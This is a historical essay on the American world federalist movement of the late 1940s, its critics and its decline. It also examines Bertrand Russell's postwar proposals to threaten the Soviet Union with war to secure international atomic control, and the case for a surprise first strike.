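| 1949 | Membership of United World Federalists | 45,000 in 720 chapters |
| June 1949 | Sponsors of a resolution in Congress | 91 representatives and 21 senators |

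Other counts of the membership in 1949 range from the "30,000 or 40,000" that one critic reported to nearly 50,000. Wofford and Daley also count more state resolutions, from more than half of the state legislatures between 1941 and 1951. Harris Wofford was an activist who had founded the movement's student wing in 1942, but the difference may come mostly from the dates covered. Robert Lee Humber, a lawyer who did much of the lobbying in the states, had persuaded North Carolina to pass its resolution in 1941, four years before the atomic bomb.

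In House Concurrent Resolution 64, members of Congress proposed that a fundamental objective of American foreign policy should be to develop the United Nations into "a world federation, open to all nations, with defined and limited powers". John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford were among the sponsors. Eight thousand people came to a rally for the resolution at Madison Square Garden. Congress held hearings on it in 1949 and 1950 but never adopted it.

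### What the polls measured

These results show that many Americans liked the idea of world federation, but they are much weaker evidence that Americans would have accepted an actual federation.

The Gallup question was the more demanding of the two because it mentioned getting rid of national armies, but it described every country disarming together and an international police force keeping the peace. As Yoder reports them, neither question covered what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused, which was the situation the country faced by 1948. Nor did either cover whether people would obey a law that a world legislature had passed despite the opposition of most Americans. Respondents could easily approve of a police force while imagining it being used only against others.

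Yoder describes the Roper figure as an increase in support, but that is hard to justify because different firms asked different questions. Starting to reform the United Nations is a much smaller step than abolishing the army. Meyer himself publicised the Roper result, in a letter to the New York Times, and he had good reason to choose a favourable poll. The candidates' questionnaire has a worse problem, because candidates who thought the idea was silly could just not reply.

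In Connecticut the federalists won almost 92 per cent of the vote. But only about 142,000 people voted on the question, in a state of some two million, on the same day as a presidential election. Most presidential voters must have skipped the question or had no chance to answer it. Those who answered were probably keener on world government than the rest.

Like the people polled, politicians could support world government without agreeing to anything specific. Resolution 64 set no timetable, transferred no powers and committed the government to no particular action, so a member of Congress could sponsor it and still vote for a larger air force. Pollsters did ask about timing in one contemporary survey, but the respondents were editors, historians, political scientists and church leaders. Only 11 per cent thought international sovereignty could come within five years, about as long as the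 better-informed forecasters expected the atomic monopoly to last.

### Whether a government can create a community

In *The Illusion of World Government*, published in Foreign Affairs in April 1949, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued against the federalists that a government needs an existing community and cannot create one. He thought people mostly obey laws because they regard the lawmakers as their own, and police can deal with a few lawbreakers only because almost everyone else cooperates. A world government would begin with hundreds of millions of people who did not think of it as theirs. If it tried to coerce a great power that had rejected its authority, the result would be a war, even if it were called law enforcement.

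Niebuhr also objected to the federalists' habit of arguing that humanity had no other choice. Meyer framed the choice in his title as peace or anarchy, and another federalist, Vernon Nash, framed it as utopia or cataclysm. But something necessary for survival can still be impossible. In *World Community and World Government*, an essay that the magazine Providence republished in 2021, Niebuhr complained about a petition in which a thousand distinguished people had asked the president to seek a world constitutional convention. He wrote that it was not enough to work out the most ideal solution to a political problem, and that one also had to deal with human nature as it is.

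Alan Cranston, who succeeded Meyer as president of United World Federalists, replied that Niebuhr's side had misunderstood what government is for. He argued that people who already get on well hardly need a government, and that people set one up when they have to live together and find it difficult to do so peacefully. Chester Bowles, another leading federalist, said a world government was meant to keep Russia and America apart and did not have to bring them together. On this view, a world government requires little community between the two countries. They need to share a wish to avoid being killed, but not a religion or an economic system.

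American history, which both sides liked to cite, does not settle the matter. The historian Harold Bradley thought the thirteen states could federate because they already had a sense of community after the Revolution. Another historian, Arthur Schlesinger, credited American unity less to the Constitution than to the Civil War. Both points are objections to federalism, but they are in some tension. If the Civil War unified the country, then a government did help create a community, though it took an enormous war. That counts against the strict version of Niebuhr's claim, but it does not help the case for world government as a way to avoid war.

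Western Europe is a better case for the federalists. France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years, and in 1951 they began to put their coal and steel industries under common institutions. They later added a common market and a shared currency. Community and government seem to have grown together, each making the other easier. But as Baratta notes, the members kept control of their own defence and foreign policy and admitted only liberal democracies. The American federalists had proposed to start by putting armies under common control, and to include Stalin's Soviet Union.

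### Hal Draper's objection from the left

The socialist writer Hal Draper also wanted a world government, but he thought the federalists had no way of getting one. In *World Government*, Draper (1949) examined the pamphlets of United World Federalists and concluded that they were trying to persuade existing governments, which would have to give up the power that their ruling groups depended on.

Draper first attacked Meyer's theory that wars come from mutual fear. If that were true, he wrote, the statesmen who had led the world into two such wars must have been idiots. He thought they had wanted things they could not all have, such as markets, colonies and raw materials. On this account, nobody wants a war, just as two dogs fighting over a bone want the bone and not the fight.

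Draper then listed what the federalists were asking of Stalin. The Soviet government would have to give up its armed forces, its secret police troops and its sole control over tariffs and currency, and it would have to let foreigners inspect its economy and arrest its citizens. A democracy might survive this, but a regime that ruled by terror and would not even publish economic statistics could not. The federalists themselves wrote that contact with the outside world would gradually spread democratic beliefs in the Soviet Union, and Draper pointed out that this was exactly why its rulers would refuse.

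Meyer answered that nobody could tell whether Soviet policy was aggressive or defensive until the United States had made a serious offer. That is reasonable, since an offer would have risked little and the reply would have been informative. But the federalists had no good plan for a refusal. They said they would then accept a federation of the willing, although they had already argued, in Clark's words and their own, that such a federation would not bring peace.

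Draper was less convincing about history. He claimed that rival powers had only ever united through conquest, and gave England and Scotland as an example, although they united by treaty in 1707 after a century of sharing a monarch. He also thought that American capitalism had to expand abroad or die, and that the capitalist economies of Europe were already dying, but Western Europe was at the start of a long boom. His simpler point about the United States holds up better. The country would have been a minority in any world legislature, and nothing in the polls suggested that Washington would let a foreign majority decide matters it considered vital. Draper's own remedy, replacing the governments with socialist ones, would have taken even longer than federalism.

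Like Draper, the federalists rejected world government by conquest. Baratta writes that they consistently resisted talk of preventive war. They therefore needed the Soviet Union's consent, which it had ruled out.

### Why the movement declined

In 1951 United World Federalists still had about 40,000 members and an income of over $180,000. Within five years it had shrunk to 17,000 members and an income of about $65,000. Yoder, who wrote about two decades after the movement's peak, attributes the decline to attacks by anti-communists and to the movement's response, which was to abandon its own ideas.

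The attacks are well documented. In February 1950 witnesses from veterans' and patriotic societies told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the organisation was subversive. A book published that year, *We Must Abolish These United States*, listed the members of Congress who had supported it. In 1952 a Senate committee approved a ban on funding any organisation that promoted "one world government or world citizenship". The charge of communism was absurd, since the Soviet Union detested the movement. Moscow radio had called Meyer the fig leaf of American imperialism, and American communists dismissed world government as a "reactionary Utopia".

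The movement's retreat is just as well documented. Cranston told the press that the organisation barred communists from membership. After a federalist play in Maryland, an American Legion official accused Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who became the organisation's president in 1952, of having spoken at a communist-front meeting in 1949. Cousins replied that he had spoken at the State Department's request, to present anti-communist views. Meyer left in 1951 for a government post, which turned out to be in the CIA. The general assembly reaffirmed universal membership in 1950, but in 1951 it endorsed a partial federation in case the Soviet Union would not join. By 1956 the platform included "Halting Communist Expansion".

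Yoder pays less attention to events outside the United States. The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 should have helped the federalists, who had been predicting it for four years. But it also removed the most valuable thing the United States could have brought to a world government. Einstein's offer of 1945 depended on a secret, which the Soviet Union no longer needed. Still, the test did not cause a collapse in membership, which fell by only 10 to 15 per cent between 1949 and 1951. Most of the loss came later.

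The Korean War, which began in June 1950, did more obvious damage. Henry Usborne, a British member of parliament, had been organising a "peoples' convention" in Geneva for that December, at which delegates elected by voters would write a world constitution without waiting for their governments. Baratta says the war put an end to it. In August a State Department official told a federalist meeting in Washington that the Soviet Union had never had any intention of joining a federation that any democrat could accept. After North Korea's invasion, few Americans were likely to argue with him. The federalists changed their minds about partial membership a year into the war, perhaps as much because of this view of the Soviet Union as because of pressure from the right.

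The timing still gives Yoder some support. The Senate testimony came four months before the invasion, so the war did not start the attacks, though it must have made them more effective. By June 1949, before the Soviet test, Draper had also noticed an anti-subversive clause in the organisation's rules.

The state legislatures began to withdraw their resolutions in the same period. Virginia's Senate said that world government would "entail the surrender of national sovereignty". The federalists had never hidden this. They called it sharing sovereignty, but their entire proposal was that nations give up the right to make war. Most likely, many legislators had voted for peace in general without thinking much about the loss of sovereignty, and changed their minds as soon as the vote became embarrassing. The withdrawals look more like a sign of shallow support than a separate cause of the movement's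 decline.

Yoder's claim that the movement would have done better by holding to its ideals is harder to accept. He quotes Cousins's later remark that the movement "was strongest when its message was purest". But the movement's strongest years also came before the Korean War, and for most of them the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb. Other federalists held out for something purer and did no better. Usborne's convention never met as planned, and a foundation with a million dollars from an heiress also failed.

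A braver organisation might have kept more of its members through the 1950s, but its programme could not have survived long without some sign of interest from Moscow, because even a complete victory in American politics would have produced only an American offer. Yoder concedes that nobody can know how the Soviet Union would have answered a serious offer. In 1948 the editor of the Christian Century, a liberal American magazine, suggested that it might refuse because, without a veto, it could be outvoted in an assembly with an American majority, which might then authorise an atomic attack on it.

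## Bertrand Russell: threaten war to obtain international control

The federalists needed Soviet consent and had no good plan for getting it. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who also thought only a world government could prevent atomic war, proposed to get that consent by threatening the Soviet Union with war while the United States alone had the bomb. He was 73 in 1945 and was known as a pacifist because he had opposed the First World War. But he had supported the second, and Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* describes him as a "non-absolute" pacifist, who thought nearly all wars were wrong and a few were necessary. He had disliked the Bolshevik government since visiting Russia soon after the revolution, and by the end of the war he thought Stalin was taking over Hitler's role.

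Philosophers still disagree about whether he advocated preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three things that he could have meant:

- Unconditional war: the West should attack the Soviet Union, now or soon.
- A threat expected to succeed: the West should go to war unless the Soviet Union accepts international control, and it will probably accept.
- A threat expected to fail: the West should go to war unless the Soviet Union accepts international control, and it will probably refuse.

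Perkins finds that Russell never advocated unconditional war. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly recommended a threat of war that he expected to succeed. His only recommendation of a threat he expected to fail was in a private letter of 1948. Russell's statements mostly support this reading, though they don't all fit it neatly.

### From a private letter to a published ultimatum

Russell's first article on the bomb appeared on 18 August 1945, according to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre. He had written it before Japan surrendered, and the editors of his papers at McMaster University note that it already argued for forcing world government on other countries.

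Two weeks later he was in despair. In a letter of 1 September to his close friend Gamel Brenan (Russell Archives, *Record Detail for 56411*), he expected an American–Soviet war that would begin with the destruction of London and last 30 years. Rebuilding civilisation would take perhaps another 500. He wrote that the world could be saved only if the United States made war on Russia within two years and used the atomic bomb to set up a world empire. He called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating" and added that it would not happen.

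In the letter, Russell therefore describes unconditional war and rejects it without saying why. He can't have been thinking only of the consequences, since he had just written that such a war would save the world. Most likely he felt the ordinary revulsion at starting a war. His next proposal suggests that making the other side an offer first was enough to overcome that revulsion.

That proposal was "Humanity's Last Chance", which the British magazine Cavalcade printed on 20 October. Russell wanted the United States to lead a confederation of nations strong enough to govern the world in military matters. The confederation could go to war, he thought, if four conditions held, which Perkins lists:

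1. A country refuses to join, and nobody can persuade it peacefully.
2. The confederation can win the war without completely exhausting itself.
3. The world government is democratic.
4. The purpose of the war is to set up a system in which wars are less likely.

Russell wrote that if the Soviet Union still refused after having time to think, all the conditions would hold, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". This sentence is awkward for his defenders, because a government that has announced it will fight over a refusal already has its reason for war. It needs to look for another only if it doubts that the rest of the world will accept the first.

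Perkins classes the article as a threat that Russell expected to succeed, although Russell gave no odds and said only that a period of hesitation might end in acquiescence. Perkins bases this classification on other articles from the same month, in which Russell was moderately hopeful. Near the end of this article, Russell admitted that his confederation was utopian, because the United States would have to give up sovereignty too. He suggested a lesser scheme in which the Americans would keep their bombs and defend any country that joined them and promised not to make its own. Perkins points out that this scheme closely resembles NATO.

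On 9 October Russell sent the article to the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, and to the American magazine publisher Henry Luce, with covering letters (*Record Detail for 56847* and *Record Detail for 56458*). He told Attlee that he would not have troubled him "but for the overwhelming importance of the matter".

Russell's speech in the House of Lords on 28 November was much gentler than his proposal five weeks earlier to make the Soviet Union join a confederation or fight. Hansard's *HL Deb 28 November 1945* contains no threat of war from him. He agreed with the government that firmness would work better than begging, and he would have given the Soviet Union the secret of the bomb only in return for real cooperation. But he had little real doubt that the Soviet government would see the danger to itself if somebody explained it frankly, and he thought scientists might do the explaining. He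 also noted that the Russians were always alone against everyone else, so one could not expect them to submit to a majority.

The speech fits none of the three formulas, and Perkins himself cites it as evidence that Russell hoped for Soviet agreement without a threat. Perhaps Russell softened his views for the audience. He spoke in the Lords only six times in nearly 40 years, according to *Russell in the Lords*. He still distrusted treaties, though. He told the peers that a ban that existed only on paper was useless, because a state planning a war loses more by obeying it than by breaking it, and that whoever held the bombs would have to be strong enough to fight a great power.

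### The addresses of 1947

By 1947 the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, and Russell was again recommending a threat of war, first in the American magazine Plain Talk in February and later that year in an address that the journal New Commonwealth published. He said it was "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way if the whole world outside Russia insisted on international control of atomic energy to the point of going to war. If it refused, he said, a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid utter ruin, because only one side would have atomic bombs.

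On 3 December he told the Royal Empire Society in London that a strong enough alliance could say to Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce. The writer Harold Nicolson, who was in the audience, reported in his Spectator column, *Marginal Comment* (Nicolson, 1947), that Russell described three ways to get a world government. The first was to ask for the great powers' consent, but they would veto it. The second was compulsion, which would mean a third world war. Russell recommended the third, a union of right-minded nations that would order the others to join or face force. Some of the liberals present were shocked. Nicolson saw that Russell had brought compulsion back after ruling it out, and wondered who would decide which nations were right-minded.

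In both addresses, Russell clearly recommends a threat that he said he expected to succeed. But on 24 November, nine days before he spoke to the Royal Empire Society, he wrote to Albert Einstein that "the only hope of peace (and that a slender one) lies in frightening Russia". Perkins mentions this letter in a footnote. A slender hope is hard to reconcile with an inclination to think that Russia would give in. Russell may have sounded more confident in public than he was, perhaps because audiences accept a threat more readily if they expect nobody will have to carry it out.

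### Why Russell would not join Einstein

Russell and Einstein wanted much the same world government, but Russell refused to work with Einstein in 1947 because he thought Einstein's plan to begin without the Soviet Union would fail. According to Blitz, Russell saw Soviet resistance as the main obstacle to a world authority, and Einstein's plan put off dealing with it.

Russell reasoned largely from the experience of the 1930s. He had supported appeasing Hitler on pacifist grounds, but later thought this was a mistake. Each concession had encouraged a larger demand, until Hitler made one that nobody could tolerate. Russell also thought that American isolationism had emboldened Hitler and would embolden Stalin. A friendly invitation with no penalty for refusing must have looked to him like more appeasement.

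Einstein's and Russell's plans both began with a union of willing countries, but they differed over what would happen to a country that stayed out. Blitz traces this difference to their views on when a pacifist may support a war. Einstein required an enemy bent on destroying life as such, while Russell thought it enough that the enemy would destroy modern civilisation, as he believed the Soviet government would.

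Blitz sides with Russell on one point, arguing that the major states accepted the League of Nations and the United Nations only after world wars, and that Einstein's invitation gave them no comparable reason to give up sovereignty. This is a fair objection to Einstein, but it gives Russell little support, because those states had just fought a war, and a threat of war might not have had the same effect.

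Russell also gave too little support for the comparison with Hitler. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan argued publicly that Soviet leaders were in no hurry and that blustering threats would make it harder for them to yield. Blitz finds no sign that Russell had read Kennan, and counts this as a weakness.

### 1948: Russell stops expecting consent

In February 1948 Communists took power in Czechoslovakia. On 6 March, in the New Leader, Russell still recommended the threat but offered "no opinion" on whether the Soviet Union would comply, which puts the article somewhere between Perkins's two kinds of threat. In April he went through six possible futures in the magazine Horizon. He thought the best would be an agreement to divide the world into two zones. An early war that the United States won was next best, then a Soviet victory, and a draw was worst. He did not believe that anyone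 could persuade the Russians they would lose a war, so he expected one. Yet he recommended a stronger Western Europe, with no ultimatum.

Russell went further in private. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, that a war would be worth fighting even though it would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries". He wrote that communism "must be wiped out". He saw a great advantage in waiting if it allowed the West to hold its lines in Germany and Italy. But he wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war," though he hoped he was wrong.

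Perkins calls this a threat expected to fail, and it is hard to read it any other way. Russell proposed making an offer that he expected the other side to reject, then fighting a war that he expected to ruin Western Europe. Blitz attributes the letter's tone to anger at the Soviet blockade of Berlin, but the timing does not quite fit. When Russell wrote the letter in May, the Russians were only interfering with traffic into the city, and the full blockade did not begin until late June.

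Russell's public statements that summer were more cautious. In June he told readers of the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter that the West should invite the Soviet Union into an alliance with arms inspections. He thought a refusal was "all too likely" and that war would probably follow sooner or later, but that for the moment the West should strengthen its defences to deter a Russian attack. In September he wrote that world government was improbable except by force, but that the West must keep looking for ways to make war less likely.

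The statement that caused him the most trouble came on 20 November 1948, in a talk at Westminster School in London. His main advice was to strengthen the Western alliance and hope the Russians would see that they could not win a war. Afterwards somebody asked what chance Britain would have of surviving another war. According to the published report, Russell saw three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in":

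- The West could fight Russia before it had atomic bombs, and win fairly quickly.
- The West could fight after Russia had atomic bombs, and win after frightful destruction.
- The West could submit.

Russell dismissed submission as unthinkable, and the choice between the two possible wars seemed clear, at least to him. The next morning, the Observer ran the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb". Nigel Lawson, who heard the talk as a pupil and later became Chancellor of the Exchequer, remembered it about half a century later as an argument for bombing the Soviet Union first.

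Perkins defends Russell's answer as a comparison of hypothetical wars, in reply to a question that assumed there would be a war. This is partly right, but one of the options Russell gave was submission, which is not a war, so he had gone beyond the question and was listing the choices open to the West. Blitz thinks listeners forgot a fourth alternative from the main part of the talk, in which there is no war because the Soviet Union accepts atomic control and some form of world government. He also found that Russell himself had asked for the words about Russian policy to be italicized before the talk went to print.

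Russell evidently cared about the "if". But in the passage where Blitz finds his fourth alternative, Russell says only that a stronger West might deter the Russians, and he does not mention them agreeing to anything. Elsewhere in the talk he said there was "singularly little hope" of creating an international force by agreement, and that the Western alliance would have to "impose itself upon the whole world". Perkins thinks he may have meant decades of military pressure and re-education, since he talked about changing what Russian schools taught. Lawson replied that Russell had expected Soviet policy to continue. The Horizon article supports Lawson, and a condition does little to limit a statement if the speaker expects it to be met. Russell was not calling for an immediate attack in the talk, but he was asking for considerably more than better defences.

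On 3 September 1949, after the Berlin blockade had ended, Russell openly called for threatening war once more. He wrote in the New Leader that the West should insist on the Baruch Plan or something like it, "even to the point of war, if necessary". The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb five days earlier, but the West did not yet know about the test.

| Date | Statement | What he expected of the Soviet Union | Closest formula |
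|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1945 | Letter to Gamel Brenan | Not relevant, since he proposed no offer | Unconditional war, described and rejected |
| 20 October 1945 | "Humanity's Last Chance" | No odds given | Threat expected to succeed, according to Perkins |
| 28 November 1945 | House of Lords speech | Agreement, after frank persuasion | None |
| 1947 | New Commonwealth address | Agreement "highly probable" | Threat expected to succeed |
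| 3 December 1947 | Royal Empire Society address | Inclined to expect agreement | Threat expected to succeed |
| 6 March 1948 | New Leader article | "No opinion" | A threat without a forecast |
| May 1948 | Letter to Walter Marseille | Refusal | Threat expected to fail |
| 1 June 1948 | Dagens Nyheter article | Refusal "all too likely" | None, since he proposed no ultimatum |
| 20 November 1948 | Westminster School talk | Little hope of agreement | Disputed; at most an implied threat |
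| 3 September 1949 | New Leader article | Some hope of agreement | Threat expected to succeed, but only tentatively |

### Preventive war or a conditional threat

Perkins calls Russell's policy a form of preventive war, but Blitz says it was only a conditional threat of war. Blitz compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he will face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, while a prosecutor who asks for a death sentence wants an execution. Blitz argues that Russell likewise wanted Soviet agreement and threatened war only to get it.

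In *Russell and Preventive War*, his answer to Blitz, Perkins mostly accepts this but objects to Blitz's first wording of the policy, which was that the West should "conditionally threaten war" if the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. To Perkins, this sounds as if the worst penalty for refusing would be a threat. Blitz changed the wording in *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War* but still held that a government that has made a threat should decide separately whether to carry it out.

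Russell's words support Perkins here. In October 1945 he wrote that a Soviet refusal would complete the conditions for a justified war, and he mentioned no second decision. In a 1959 television interview, John Freeman asked him whether he would have been prepared to use atomic bombs on the Russians if they had not given way. Russell said he would, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

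Blitz also argues that preventive war would have gone against Russell's principles, because Russell accepted war only in self-defence against an attack that endangered civilisation. But none of the four conditions of October 1945 requires an attack, and they allow the confederation to fight a country for refusing to join. Blitz later likened the policy to the American demand in 2001 that the Taliban stop sheltering al-Qaeda, but al-Qaeda had just attacked the United States, whereas the Soviet Union would have faced war for staying out of the confederation.

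A war begun for that reason would have been preventive, because no Soviet attack was imminent and Russell wanted any war to come before Soviet bombs made it worse. Blitz is still right that recommending a threat differs from recommending the war. The policy is probably best called a conditional threat of preventive war, though neither of them uses that term.

In *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (1984), Douglas Lackey, another philosopher, reads "Humanity's Last Chance" as demanding that the Soviet Union abandon its sovereignty. He argues that with an ultimatum like that, a conditional call for war is virtually the same as an unconditional one. Perkins replies that the confederation would have taken away only the right to arm and make war. Russell said explicitly in 1948 that countries could keep their own form of government, including socialism. And a government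 that gives in, however unwillingly, is better off than if it had lost an atomic war.

Lackey's reading is most convincing for the article he was discussing. In the New Commonwealth address, Russell asked only for international control of atomic energy, which the American government said it was willing to accept for itself. Perkins does make the larger demand sound easier to accept than it was, since the Soviet government had already called ordinary inspection incompatible with its sovereignty. Still, the demand gave the Soviet government a choice, even if it hated the terms, and a humiliating treaty would have done the people of Moscow far less harm than an atomic bomb.

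Lackey's *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"* (1996) also argues, more generally, that everyone who intends to do something does so on some conditions, so no war is ever unconditional and the distinction between conditional and unconditional preventive war is empty. This does little for his case, because what matters is whether the threatened side can do anything to prevent the attack. Under Russell's plan the Soviet Union could, whereas nothing it did would have satisfied the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly wanted to bomb it at once.

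### Whether it matters that he expected to succeed

Perkins thinks that Russell was less to blame because he expected the Soviet Union to give way. Lackey disagrees, and imagines two serial killers who each resolve to murder the next girl they meet in a pink polka-dot dress. One thinks he has a five per cent chance of meeting such a girl, and the other thinks he has a ten per cent chance. Lackey thinks they are equally wicked, because what counts is what each has resolved to do.

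Perkins (1996), in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, adds a third killer who thinks the chance is 95 per cent. This killer is surely worse than someone who would have dropped the plan if the chance had been anywhere near that high. Perkins says that Russell resembled the more reluctant man, because Russell stopped proposing the threat once he thought it would fail, and that Russell was less blameworthy but still at fault.

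A robber who demands money at gunpoint is a closer comparison to Russell than these killers, who aren't trying to get anyone to do anything. If the robber expects his victim to pay and would rather not shoot, he is less guilty than a murderer, though not innocent. But he threatens the person who can hand over the money. Stalin would have decided how to answer Russell's ultimatum, and if he had refused, ordinary Russians who had no say would have died.

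Perkins's defence also depends on Russell having given up the threat when he lost his confidence. In public he largely did, apart from the New Leader article in March 1948. In private he was still recommending it that May, when he expected war. Blitz concludes from the Horizon article that Russell's support for threats never depended on his forecast. Perkins answers that this article contains no ultimatum, which is true, but the letter to Marseille does support Blitz's conclusion and makes Russell harder to excuse. Blitz would rather judge Russell by his preference, which was always to avoid war, but most people who threaten war would also prefer to get what they want without fighting.

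Lackey's better point is that anyone who proposes to risk a war has a duty to find out how likely it is, and Russell had very little information about how the Soviet government would react. Perkins thinks Russell had good reasons for optimism: the war had devastated the Soviet Union, its army was sending men home, and it had no atomic bomb. But these facts don't justify calling it "highly probable" that Stalin would yield. Russell was no better informed about how a war would go. When someone at Westminster School asked why he expected a quick victory, he said that "some people who knew" had told him so.

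Lackey also argues that a threat works only if the other side believes it, and that Stalin would have believed Truman only if Truman had publicly committed himself to dropping the bomb. Russell's advice would therefore have produced either a failed bluff or a real commitment to kill large numbers of people. Nicolson noticed the same difficulty in 1947, writing that a peaceful power would have scruples about using the bomb and that everyone else would know it. Russell made clear in his answer to Freeman that he intended a real commitment.

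### How the hydrogen bomb changed his policy

The first Soviet atomic bomb ended the monopoly that Russell's threat depended on, but he did not become a nuclear pacifist. In March 1950 he still thought war better than letting the Kremlin rule the world. According to Blitz, he also supported developing hydrogen bombs to deter the Soviet Union.

Russell changed his position after both countries had tested hydrogen devices, the United States in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953. In 1954 a large American test contaminated a wide area of the Pacific. That April a correspondent named David Lewes urged him to speak about the tests on the BBC (McMaster University, 2019). In August Russell wrote that organised war had become incompatible with the survival of the human race, and in December he gave the broadcast, "Man's Peril".

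Russell's new proposals no longer relied on frightening one side. He hoped that neutral countries, especially India, would study the effects of nuclear war and use their findings to influence both superpowers. He was also able to work with Einstein in the mid-1950s. When the neutral countries did not take up his proposal, he turned to the disarmament movement. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) he argued that Britain should give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. He also compared the Cold War to "Chicken", a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Lackey found no earlier use of the comparison in the leading works on nuclear strategy from those years. Threatening war in 1947 would have been a similar game, although Russell then seems to have believed that only one side was likely to be devastated.

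Russell said in 1959 that his aim had always been to prevent war and that his policy had changed because circumstances had. The conditions he set out in October 1945 partly support him. One was that the confederation could win without exhausting itself. Nobody could expect that of a war with hydrogen bombs on both sides, so he could drop the threat without giving up the principle. But he had also changed his mind about how bad a Soviet victory would be compared with a war. In 1945 he preferred all the chaos of atomic war to world rule by a government as evil as the Nazis, and he put the Soviet government in much the same category. By the late 1950s he thought submitting to it would be better than war, though he hoped disarmament would spare everyone the choice. The bombs had become far more destructive, and Perkins thinks Stalin's death in 1953 also made a difference.

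### Denials and an admission

Russell spent much of the 1950s arguing about what he had said in the 1940s. A week after the Westminster School talk, he wrote to The Observer that he had not urged immediate war with Russia, but had urged the democracies to be ready to use force and to make this clear. In his Nobel Prize lecture in 1950 he proposed, half joking, that anyone who advocated preventive war should have to spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. Blitz takes this as a sign that Russell did not think he had ever advocated it himself.

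In November 1950, shortly before the lecture, a columnist in the New Statesman claimed that Russell had wanted to start dropping bombs on Moscow. In a long reply, which the magazine printed in April 1951, Russell admitted that at the time of the Baruch Plan he had thought threats might induce the Russians to accept it. In 1953 he told The Nation that the story of his supporting "a preventive atom war" was "a Communist invention", but he referred its readers to the 1951 letter. These denials were accurate if preventive war means attacking without first offering terms, but anyone who read only the first sentence of the 1953 letter would have been misled.

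In October 1954, the Saturday Review published the letter to Marseille. Russell had given permission without rereading it. He explained on the same page that he had thought the threat of war might compel the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. That was true of his 1947 speeches, but in the letter he had said the Russians would not yield without war.

In March 1959 Freeman asked Russell whether it was true that he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell answered. He said he had not advocated a nuclear war, but had wanted to put great pressure on the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan, and had thought it might be necessary to go to war if they kept refusing. He thought they would probably have given way. When a reader pointed to his 1953 denial, Russell replied that he had believed it at the time because he had "completely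 forgotten" ever favouring such a threat. This can't be right, since he had referred readers in the 1953 letter to his own admission of two years before. By 1962 he was asking a correspondent to help end the "fiction" that he had advocated war against the Soviet Union.

Russell's biographer Ronald Clark concluded that Russell was trying to hide the episode. Blitz thinks Russell's critics wore him down until he confused his own positions. Perkins suspects that Russell remembered badly and also wanted to draw attention away from the Marseille letter, which would have embarrassed a leader of the peace movement. Planned concealment seems unlikely, because Russell himself brought up the 1947 Plain Talk article in his 1959 reply, though his critic had not mentioned it. But Perkins has a point about the Marseille letter, because Russell's mistakes consistently made it look milder than it was.

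Russell never concluded that the threat had been wrong at the time. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969), he still maintained that it had been possible just after the war to enforce some control over atomic weapons. He also wrote that he had given his advice casually, in 1948, with no real hope that anyone would follow it, and had soon forgotten it. But he had been giving much the same advice since October 1945, when he sent it to the Prime Minister.

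## Von Neumann, the generals and the case for striking first

Russell wanted to give Stalin a choice before any bombs fell. Some Americans thought an ultimatum would be a mistake because Stalin would learn that an attack might be coming. While he considered his answer, he could have moved his bombers to remote airfields, sent people and machinery out of the cities, and ordered his army into Western Europe. An attack without warning would come before he could do much of this.

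The argument also depended on the belief that most bombers would get through whatever the defenders did. If so, the best way to stop them was to destroy them on the ground, which only the side that attacked first could do. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, explains that when weapons favour the attacker, two countries of similar strength may both prefer peace, yet each would rather start a war than let the other start it. When one country is much stronger, only that country has a reason to attack. The United States was roughly in that position before 1949.

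A short calculation shows when it makes sense to skip the ultimatum. Let S be the cost of a war that begins by surprise, and U the larger cost of a war that follows a refused ultimatum. If a is the probability that the other side accepts, the expected cost of an ultimatum is (1 − a) × U. Attacking at once is cheaper only if

S < (1 − a) × U, which is the same as a < 1 − S/U.

If losing surprise makes the war twice as bad, the ultimatum is better as soon as acceptance is more likely than refusal. If it makes the war only a tenth worse, a 10 per cent chance of acceptance is enough. Before August 1949 a warning would probably have done the United States fairly little harm, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to hide or launch. Every Soviet bomb after that made surprise more valuable. The case for giving no warning was therefore weakest in the years when an attack would have been safest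 for Americans. Supporters of attacking without warning could answer that Stalin might accept the terms and then cheat, which the calculation ignores.

### Von Neumann's remark

Writers usually illustrate this position with John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He had worked on the design of the atomic bomb, advised the Air Force on nuclear weapons, and helped found game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. He is supposed to have said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow ..." and to have added that if someone proposed five o'clock today, he would ask why not one o'clock.

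The quotation seems to come from Blair (1957), *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary in the 25 February issue of Life magazine. Blair writes that von Neumann "was remarking" this in 1950, which sounds more like a habit than a single occasion. He doesn't say who heard it or where, and von Neumann was no longer alive to correct him. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Life also gave no source for another famous story in the obituary, in which von Neumann solves in his head a problem that computers at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force research organisation, could not solve. Blair had evidently talked to people who knew von Neumann well, including his wife, so the remark may be authentic, but it is second-hand at best.

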